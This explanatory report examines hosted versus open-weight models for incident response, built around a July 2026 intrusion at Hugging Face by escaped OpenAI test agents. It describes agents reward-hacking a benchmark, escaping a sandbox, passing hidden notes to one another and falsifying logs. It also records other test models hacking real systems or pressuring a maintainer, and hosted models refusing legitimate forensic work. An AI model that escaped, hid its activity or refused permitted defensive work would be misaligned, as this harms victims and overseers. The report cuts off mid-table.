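# Why defenders may need open-weight models when a frontier lab's agent is the attacker

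## Hosted models, open-weight models and the work of incident response

Incident response means detecting, analysing and containing a break-in to computer systems, then repairing the damage. Security teams now use large language models for parts of this work, and the most capable models usually come from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. When Hugging Face's staff tried to study the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Whether other defenders should prepare to do the same depends first on how hosted and open-weight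 models differ.

### Who controls the model

A language model's weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and enough hardware can run the model. With a hosted model, only the provider has the weights. The customer sends a prompt over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and gets an answer back. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way. According to Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI*, their makers keep code and settings private and use licence terms to govern how people use the models, mostly for a fee.

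An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for others to download and run under a licence, the terms of which vary. Meta released LLaMA's weights in February 2023 under terms that ruled out commercial use, while later models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had looser terms and spread quickly, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*. A defender who runs such a model on machines it controls is self-hosting it. A defender can also pay a company for access to an open-weight model that the company runs, which for the defender is much like using a hosted model.

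| | Hosted model | Open-weight model rented through an API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The hosting company, and anyone who downloads them | The defender, and anyone else who downloads them |
| Who sees the prompts | The provider | The hosting company | The defender |
| Who can change or withdraw the model | The provider | The hosting company, for its own service | The defender |
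| Who sets the refusals | The provider, through training and separate filters | The developer, through training; the hosting company, through any filters it adds | The developer, through training; the defender can retrain the model or swap it for another |

In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia lists what forensic examiners gain from local models: the data stays in-house, large volumes cost less to process, and commercial providers' content restrictions and rate limits no longer apply. She teaches a course on this subject at the training company SANS, so she has some stake in the answer, though she also advises examiners to keep using commercial models where those do the job better. Her list slightly overstates the freedom from content restrictions. Self-hosting removes the provider's safety classifier, a separate program that blocks requests or answers it judges dangerous, but it does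 not remove any tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the weights. Unlike customers of a hosted model, defenders who run their own can take steps to reduce that tendency.

Defenders who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company give up most of the advantages of running it themselves. They still send their prompts, including any stolen passwords and customer records, to another company, which can add filters, change the version it serves or close the account. But if one host turns them away, another may offer the same weights, and defenders with the hardware can download them. Knowing that a security team uses an open-weight model is therefore not enough to understand its position, which also depends on whose machines the model runs on.

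Open source also requires more than open weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on its definition of open source AI, a developer must supply the parameters, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and information about the training data, all on terms that let others use, study, modify and share the system. The developer doesn't have to release all the training data. Medical records, for example, can stay private if the developer describes them in detail. Even so, volunteers who checked well-known models against the definition failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, and passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. A defender can run a model from either list, and the missing code and data matter more to someone who wants to know how the model came to behave as it does.

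Both hosted and open-weight models can drive an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. (The three US agencies use "super intelligence" where earlier government texts use "AI", but their definition doesn't require any particular level of intelligence.) An agent typically combines at least one generative model with scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser. Larger systems contain several agents and more software to coordinate them. Attackers and defenders can use the same design. An agent that can explore a network to break into it can also read through the logs of a break-in if it is given different tools and a different goal.

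### The steps of a response, and what a model does in each

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current US guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced a guide from 2012. Incidents were fairly rare then and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guidance groups security work under six headings. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Analysis, containment, removal and most of the reporting fall under Respond.

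Nelson and colleagues say little about AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft also from NIST, is the nearest official text on the subject. It lists uses of AI that defenders have found or are trying out.

Detection starts with tools that monitor networks, machines, user accounts and outside service providers for anything odd, including indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder such as a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. These tools raise far more alerts than people can read, so Nelson and colleagues want software to reduce them to a manageable number. A language model can do part of this by setting aside harmless alerts, connecting those that seem related and passing the serious ones to a person. Hugging Face caught its intruder with a system of this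 kind. The team declares an incident once the events meet criteria that the organisation set in advance.

The next stage is analysis, which includes forensic analysis, the use of logs and other traces to reconstruct what the intruder did, reached and took. Investigators establish the order of events, the machines and accounts involved at each point, the flaws that let the intruder in and the root cause behind them. They also judge how far the intrusion spread, which Nelson and colleagues call one of the hardest parts. They warn that a team that searches only the machines it already suspects may leave the intruder at work on others indefinitely. Hugging Face gave its models most of these jobs: rebuilding the timeline, extracting indicators of compromise, listing the credentials the intruder had touched, and telling real damage from decoys. A model must read the attacker's own commands and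 code to do this work, and the hosted models' filters blocked requests at this stage.

Analysis also produces evidence. Under the NIST guidance, investigators should record what they do and preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect. Most malware infections never reach a court, so not every case needs a formal chain of custody, which is a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. But a team rarely knows at the start whether its case will go to court. If a model did part of the analysis, the prompts and its answers arguably belong in the record too.

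Containment means stopping the intrusion from spreading, for instance by moving an infected machine to an isolated network or halting a compromised program. Speed matters, and Megas and colleagues see a role for AI both in recommending steps and in carrying out some of them, such as an automatic lockdown. A model needs only information to recommend a step, but to act it also needs the authority to shut things down, and a mistaken shutdown can do damage. Sometimes a team lets an intruder carry on inside a decoy system in order to learn more. Nelson and colleagues want lawyers to discuss that plan first, because the delay gives the intruder time to reach other systems. Their guidance allows automatic containment but also lets people choose the measures by hand.

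Removal, which NIST calls eradication, eliminates the intruder's means of staying or returning. The team deletes malware, disables the accounts the intruder took over, and finds and closes every flaw the intruder used. During recovery, the team brings systems back into service by restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines, installing patches and changing passwords, after checking that the backups carry no trace of the intruder. Against a very skilled attacker whose methods remain partly unknown, the team may have to replace the hardware. The two steps overlap so much in practice that it is convenient to call both remediation. For this stage, Megas and colleagues mention models that read source code for vulnerabilities, help decide which systems to restore first and draft the messages an organisation sends out during recovery. These tasks place different demands on a model than log analysis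 does, since a faulty patch can leave a system open to attack, while a mistake in a timeline can mislead an investigator.

Reporting continues throughout the response. An organisation has to keep its own responders and contractors informed, notify customers and regulators where the law requires it, answer the press, and often share technical details with other likely targets. At the end it writes an account of the incident and its lessons. Drafting these documents and converting indicators of compromise into the standard formats that security teams exchange are ordinary tasks for a language model. But the material is sensitive. Nelson and colleagues point out that incident records can describe flaws that attackers have exploited and name staff who may have behaved improperly.

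At each of these steps, a hosted model brings another company into the response. In NIST's guidance on outside firms that help with incidents, Nelson and colleagues observe that these firms often have privileged access to a client's systems and may see its sensitive data. They tell organisations to plan for a dishonest insider or a break-in at the firm. They had security contractors and cloud companies in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a model provider that receives a victim's logs. Megas and colleagues address AI directly, advising defenders whose tools depend on an outside API to coordinate with its provider during an incident. This advice is sensible as long as the provider has no part in the incident itself.

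### How a frontier lab's agent becomes the intruder

A frontier lab's agent can become an attacker by escaping from the lab's own tests of how well its models can hack. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July incident that it runs such tests with certain safeguards off to measure a model's full ability. It relies on a sandbox, a sealed environment, to contain the agents. In July the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. NIST, NSA and CISA call this type of event a control incident, meaning that an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, and gets past the operator's controls in doing so.

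The victim of an escape knows very little beyond the commands, stolen credentials and traffic from unfamiliar machines that it can see. Three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face guessed that the model behind it was either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any, but neither guess was right. The lab that runs the agent has much better records, but it can only share what it has noticed. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and told Hugging Face of the connection on 20 July.

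A customer can also misuse an agent that a lab sells. Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent to automate attacks on about 30 targets, as summarised in OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*. The victim can see little more than it could if an agent had escaped, since the traffic comes from machines the attacker chose and doesn't necessarily show which model is being used. The provider has the customer's account, payment record and prompts. It can warn the targets if it spots the abuse, and a victim may well first learn from the provider which model was used.

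The remaining route is hijacking, in which an agent doing legitimate work for its owner reads a web page, email or file containing an outsider's hidden instructions and follows them. This is called prompt injection, and it is one kind of attack on agents. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released for comment a draft taxonomy of such attacks and the defences against them. If the victim is the agent's own user, the victim knows which model the agent runs on and who provides it, and probably has a log of what the agent did. But the victim may not know why the agent did it, because the hidden text could be in anything the agent read. If the agent belongs to a supplier, the victim sees only a trusted account behaving strangely.

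Official schemes sort these cases by cause. Under the definition used by NIST, NSA and CISA, only the escaped agent is a control incident, because they count an agent under prompt injection as instructed, and a customer who orders an attack has also instructed the agent. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, instead puts attacks on an AI system, such as prompt injection, in one category and harm from misuse or malfunction in another, so the escaped agent and the misused one fall together. Both schemes are reasonable for a regulator or a lab looking back, but they are less help to a victim in the first hours, because they depend on who, if anyone, told the agent to act, and the victim's logs may not contain that. The victim may have to start investigating, and choose a model to help, before it can tell whether that model's provider is also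 the source of the attack.

At that point, a hosted model may refuse the work. Its provider may have a stake in what the investigation finds, cut off access, or see evidence that the victim needs to keep confidential. The victim may also be unable to check or repeat the analysis afterwards. Which of these problems can arise in any intrusion, and which arise only when the provider's own agent is the intruder?

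## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and similar cases

When its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a program with a flaw and must produce a working attack. Some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own runs, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks its agents later discussed with one another. An agent that couldn't solve its task as intended rarely gave up and often looked for a way to cheat, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

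The agents ran on two models. Most of the intrusion was carried out with an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with long tasks and to work in groups, and had no plans to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, with its usual safeguards reduced for the test. One agent running on GPT-5.6 executed code on a Hugging Face production machine, and others read protected data. A victim that wanted help with its logs could therefore have opened an account and used one of the models involved in the attack, but with its usual safeguards on.

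OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before July. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the internal package server, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity at about that time. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. A week later the package server was overloaded and went down. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not yet understand how much the notes mattered.

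On 8 July agents escaped again through another previously unknown flaw in the server's software and reached the public internet. They turned to Hugging Face because they inferred it might host the benchmark's data and solutions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, supports this reading. In a passage reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 700 agents in the attack and think the agents were mainly looking for clues to the scoring method, not the answers themselves.

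### The intrusion day by day

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The table lists Hugging Face's daily counts, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, alongside the main events in OpenAI's report.

| Date | Actions Hugging Face reconstructed | Main events, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take control of an exposed application on the cloud service Modal and start to work from it |
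| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and shares them with the others |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines for the first time and take full control of one |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Agents reach further groups of machines and copy private datasets |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Agents download private source code and propose a change to it |

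The total starts two days before the agents first broke into any of Hugging Face's own machines, so it includes more than their actions on those machines. The pace was uneven, with more than two fifths of the activity on the Saturday. That afternoon, the agents ran their first command on one of the workers, which process the datasets that users upload. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

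By the end they had run code on 41 workers and taken full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They had administrator access to one connected cluster and had started a program with high privileges in another. They took production credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. The credentials included some for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

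Customers seem to have been less affected. In the text that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says that five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed. The company also found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The agents altered a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but nobody merged it and it never reached the live service. Many organisations download models and software from Hugging Face, so a change that went live could have spread the intrusion to some of them.

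OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July, in an update to its first announcement, that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services using credentials exposed on the internet. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI had found no other activity by its models on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Most of these facts come from the two companies involved. OpenAI's report comes from the party responsible, and outsiders have seen only part of the records behind it. However, the report agrees with Hugging Face's own findings on the main points, and OpenAI has publicly corrected itself. It called the internal model "pre-release" on 21 July, then said a week later that it had never meant to release the model.

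Some of the agents tried to erase or falsify the record of their own work, which is another source of doubt. OpenAI found that these attempts did not affect the logs its monitors read, while Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. There may also be activity that neither company has described. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on public data about Hugging Face to name more accounts that the agents appear to have used. The figures for machines and repositories are probably best read as what the companies have confirmed, and the true extent could be somewhat larger.

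### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of Monday 13 July, after the agents had done most of their work over the preceding weekend. The company later announced improvements that included an alarm that reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old one was slower at weekends. By Thursday 16 July, when it disclosed the intrusion publicly, it had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected. It had also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It still did not know which model had powered the attack, so much of the urgent work of containment and repair evidently doesn't depend on knowing that.

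The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer that had read the disclosure and wanted to know whether the intruder had reached any of its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, but the technical report is later and more detailed.) Apparently nobody at OpenAI connected the disclosure, which described an attack by a swarm of AI agents, with the company's own record, less than two weeks old, of agents taking over an internal server.

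Responders discovered the intrusion through a separate attack. On 19 July, agents in other test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool raised an alert shortly after noon UTC. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, though they had no reason yet to link the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company, and they wrote to Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

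Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It told Hugging Face that day and announced it publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face thus worked for about a week without knowing who had made its attacker, largely because of how the agents operated. They reached Hugging Face through the application on Modal and several public web tools, rather than directly from OpenAI, and signed in with the leaked tokens of real Hugging Face users. They passed commands and results to one another through datasets on Hugging Face's own site. The software that ran the agents looked to Hugging Face like a security research tool, which many people could have been using.

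The address of the OpenAI server was a better clue. It's unclear when Hugging Face found it, or whether anyone there could have recognised it as OpenAI's before the companies spoke. Even if someone had, the address would have shown only that traffic had passed through one of OpenAI's machines, and an outside hacker who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. Somebody had to check OpenAI's own logs to tell whether the source was a hacker or an escaped test.

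OpenAI already had those logs but hadn't searched them for this activity. The alert on 19 July was set off by an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that attack, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what the agents had done, and a future escape may look different.

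Once OpenAI began investigating, it found much that Hugging Face could not have seen. On 20 July alone, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. Even Hugging Face's fullest account of the intrusion, its technical timeline, draws partly on information from OpenAI.

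Hugging Face had to choose its tools before it was known that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. Its disclosure does not name the commercial providers whose filters blocked its first attempts to analyze the attack logs. If OpenAI was one of them, Hugging Face was sending the logs to the company whose agents had produced them, without either company knowing it.

### Other incidents with frontier models

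OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and disclosed a week later that three Claude models had got into or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations. One model reached a production database. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

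These models already had internet access and did not have to break out. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner on the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. They got in through common weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself contrasted its case with OpenAI's and called its own a failure of containment.

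For a victim, the cause of an intrusion may matter less than how the news arrives. Two of the three organisations did not know anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic took about seven months to notice it. The July review missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts, many from outside its cyber tests, and found nothing else as serious.

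The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that in one of its own tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This test was configured with internet access, possibly by design, and ran without cyber safeguards. The institute reports that no harm resulted. The institute was running the agent, but a different organisation had made the model, so a maintainer who traced the fake accounts to the institute would still have had to ask whose model was behind them.

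In other cases people directed the attack. An espionage campaign run through Claude Code became public in November 2025 because Anthropic reported what its customers had been doing. Attacks don't always become public this way. The wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one person who used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security made that case public after it recovered materials belonging to the attacker. The page is a secondary source, but if it is right about the two platforms, neither provider would have had the complete record of the attack.

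### How representative the central case is

In the Hugging Face intrusion, as in all the test incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute, the agents were running without the cyber safeguards that providers put on the models they sell. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that agents using the instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often as agents with the plainer set-up it uses to test research models. This is OpenAI's own figure and covers one benchmark, but it fits the known escapes, which happened in tests rather than in ordinary use by customers.

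The Hugging Face intrusion differs from the other cases in scale and method. OpenAI calls it the first known attack by a group of agents acting without authorisation. OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic's models mostly got in through weak passwords. An organisation that prepares only for an intruder like the one at Hugging Face would be preparing for the rarest kind among these few cases. But models are improving quickly, and attacks that took an unreleased research model in July 2026 may not stay rare.

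Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. Its automated detection was good enough to catch the agents, and its staff could reconstruct thousands of actions. It had the machines to run a large open-weight model and, as a company that hosts models, knew how to use one. The agents also had a reason to go there, because it might hold benchmark data. A hospital or a small manufacturer would be a less likely target for a model trying to cheat on a test, but it would also be much less likely to notice an intruder or have a suitable model ready.

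It is hard to say how often such incidents happen. Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement, and other developers may have had incidents that they haven't looked for. However, Anthropic's wider search of hundreds of millions of transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is modest evidence that such incidents are rare.

Hugging Face had to pick a model while any provider might turn out to be the source of the attack. Only a victim that detects the intrusion before the lab does faces this problem. The two organisations that heard from Anthropic knew from the start whose model had been in their systems, and could have avoided that provider's models if they wished. But they had not detected the intrusions themselves, so they began with Anthropic's description of what its model had done and whatever traces were left in their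 own logs, which in the January case would have been about seven months old.

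## Why hosted models refuse forensic work

Hugging Face first took its attack logs to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Fortune (2026). James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, had named the same models on 24 July, three days before the timeline came out. The intruders were OpenAI's agents and Anthropic had no part in the attack, so a conflict of interest can't explain these refusals. Hugging Face's disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, so its staff may have tried OpenAI's models as well. But the Anthropic refusals show that a victim can meet this problem whoever is behind the intrusion.

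### Training, classifiers and fallback models

Some refusals come from the model itself. During training, developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. It learns a general tendency that is stored in its weights, not in a list of banned topics that someone could look up or edit. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. It may decline outright, suggest asking a professional, or give general advice that leaves out the details. An analyst can easily mistake that general advice for help.

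A safety classifier is separate from the model. It reads the request, the answer or both, and estimates how likely the text is to be dangerous. If the estimate exceeds a threshold the provider has set, the system stops the request. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also more defenders. The provider can relax its classifiers for particular customers without retraining the model, and Anthropic's scheme for vetted security workers relies on this.

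OpenAI makes the same distinction in a troubleshooting guide for its security customers. In a model-level refusal, the model replies but declines to help. A system-level measure takes effect before the reply is complete, and can block the request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Software that calls the model through an API may get the error code `cyber_policy` instead of an answer.

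A fallback sends a request to a different, usually weaker model. According to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability, but Anthropic added classifiers and fallbacks to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Fallbacks seem fairly rare in ordinary use. AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5*, a digest of posts about the launch, gives Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions and the testing company Artificial Analysis's figure of about 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index, most of them scientific questions. Neither figure is a good guide to forensic work, where nearly every request concerns hacking.

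A fallback to a weaker model can do more harm to an investigation than a block, because the work continues. If an analysis program sends hundreds of requests and doesn't record which model answered each one, the finished timeline will mix findings from the stronger and weaker models. The weaker model will probably have handled the parts with the most attack code. OpenAI's customers may see a message when a fallback happens, depending on the product they use, but an unattended program has to be written to check for it.

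### Why attack logs set off the safeguards

In a typical forensic request, an analyst asks what a command did, when, and to which machine, and has to paste in the command. Hugging Face's requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit payloads, the code that an attack delivers once it has found a way in. They also contained traces of command and control, the channel an intruder uses to direct the programs it has planted. Providers built their safety filters to catch this kind of text. Anthropic's safeguards treated analyzing an exploit almost the same as using it, according to *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Antipov, 2026), a report on an essay by David Bianco of the security group Cisco Talos.

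Providers have some reason to refuse to explain attack code, because a clear explanation of how a payload works helps a defender but also helps someone who has copied the payload and can't get it to run. If a provider allowed every request to explain attack code and blocked only requests to write it, attackers would soon learn to ask for explanations.

The deeper difficulty is that the text often contains no information about who sent it. A filter's problem can be written as a rule of probability:

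odds of a defender after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a defender would send this text ÷ chance that an attacker would)

Suppose nine defenders paste in a certain exploit for every attacker who does. If both would word the request the same way, the odds are still nine to one after the filter reads it, so the filter can only stop all ten people or let all ten through. A more intelligent filter would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the defenders from the attacker.

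In practice the fraction is rarely exactly one. Thousands of time-stamped log entries would be harder for an attacker to fake than a single piece of code, and a long conversation reveals more than one request. However, an attacker can easily copy a defender's phrasing, including a claim to be authorised. A provider learns more from evidence that is hard to fake, such as a checked identity or an employer with a public record of security work. Trusted access programmes collect this evidence before the first request.

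### How small refusal rates stop large investigations

As an illustration, suppose a program sends a hosted model a log of 17,600 actions, about as many as Hugging Face reconstructed, in batches of 50. That makes 352 requests. If the provider's safeguards had a 2% chance (an invented rate) of blocking each request, independently of the others, they would block about 7 on average (352 × 0.02). The chance that they would block none is 0.98^352, or about 0.08%.

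An analyst who asks the same model a few questions a day might not notice a 2% refusal rate for weeks, but an investigation on this scale is almost certain to run into it. Even if the safeguards blocked only one request in a thousand, there would be a 30% chance of at least one block in the log.

Smaller batches help with part of the problem. If single log entries set off the blocks, a rate of 2% per batch means the whole log contains about seven such entries. The blocks would hold back about 350 actions in batches of 50, but only about 35 in batches of 5. But the program would have to send 3,520 requests, and a model that sees five actions at a time can't easily connect the theft of a password with its use several hours later.

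Assuming that blocks are independent is also optimistic. Attack code tends to come in bursts, so real blocks would probably cluster around the hours when the intruder was breaking into something. The average would still be about seven blocks, and the chance of having none would be somewhat higher, but the blocks would affect the parts of the attack that investigators most need to understand. Hugging Face's actual refusal rate must have been far above 2%, since its staff gave up on the hosted models and moved the work elsewhere.

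### OpenWorker and OpenCode

The AI researcher Andrew Ng had similar trouble when his team reviewed the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office tasks that he had helped release the week before (Ng, 2026, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*). The team first tried two hosted tools, Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. Codex mapped possible routes of attack quite well before it refused to continue. The team then completed the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, using OpenWorker itself as the agent software.

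Ng writes that he can see no security benefit in refusing to help a team find problems in its own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so anyone could submit it, call it their own and use the flaws against the people who run it. Ng also has a stake, because OpenWorker is meant to work with any model and he campaigns for open weights in his letter. Still, his team's request was ordinary. In October 2026, Anthropic listed finding vulnerabilities in your own source code among the tasks that any user can do without special approval. By that standard, the refusal by Fable's safeguards was a mistake, unless Anthropic loosened its policy after the refusal.

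The evidence from OpenCode is thinner. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent whose Console service stores customers' keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on the night of 16 October 2026, intruders got into an old system that OpenCode was about to retire, and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console users. Some customers found hundreds of dollars in charges that they had not made, according to *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* (Сизов, 2026). The same article, from a Ukrainian news site, describes the response as a sign that companies without vetted access to less restricted models increasingly have difficulty defending themselves against large AI-driven attacks.

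This implies that OpenCode had no vetted access when the attack came, but the article doesn't identify a model that refused or a request that a filter blocked. OpenCode's most urgent job was to warn customers to replace their keys, which takes little analysis of attack code. The case shows that even a company that builds AI agents can lack vetted access when it is attacked, but it adds little to the evidence on refusals.

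### Measured refusal rates

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on a larger scale, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024, so the figures are out of date for current models. A program searched the replies for typical refusal phrases, and the researchers counted flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers together.

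The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5% and GPT-4o refused 10.2%. Llama, an open-weight model, still refused 6.6%.

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weak points) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

At the rate for incident response, a model would refuse about 67 of the 352 requests in the example above. The zero refusal rate for log analysis seems to conflict with what happened at Hugging Face, whose staff were analysing logs. Campbell and colleagues note that the students' log requests shared little vocabulary with attacks, whereas Hugging Face's logs were full of payloads. Refusals apparently depend much more on the content of a request than on the name of the task. A hosted model could therefore answer every request when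 a team tests it on routine logs, and still refuse the team's requests during an attack.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. This suggests that the models reacted to more than single words. Defenders who replace "exploit" with a milder word may get fewer refusals, but a request that is plainly about an attack will still resemble one.

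Claiming authorisation seemed to make refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, compared with 11.6% of requests without such claims. When the researchers removed the claims from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate these claims with attempts to trick them, which is consistent with how easily an attacker can make the same claims.

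The most quoted result rests on weaker evidence. Models refused half of the requests that combined attack words with a claim of authorisation, the highest refusal rate in the study. But the published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack words and that roughly ten of those also claimed authorisation, which is too few to support a precise figure.

Campbell and colleagues also argue that refusals are harder on automated defenders than on people. A person can rephrase a request or do the job by hand, but an agent may fail at that step and report the task as complete, with the system still exposed. This is plausible for a badly built agent, although an agent can be written to notice a refusal and call for help. Campbell and colleagues go too far in claiming that attackers face no such friction, because an attacker who wants the strongest hosted models has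 to get past the same safeguards, which are meant partly to make that difficult.

It's unclear whether newer models refuse more or less of this work. Cisco Talos observes that providers' guardrails become more restrictive as models get better at hacking, and the experiences of Hugging Face and Ng fit that. The study looked only at the text of replies, so it may provide little evidence about the separate classifiers and fallbacks that now cause many of the interruptions.

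### What trusted access programmes offer

Providers' main answer to the problem is to vet defenders and relax the safeguards for those who pass. The two large programmes are OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* explains that the abilities that help network defenders also help attackers, and that identity checks reduce the risk of misuse without removing it. The table shows both programmes as they stood in late 2026.

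| Tier | Who can apply | Main work covered | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
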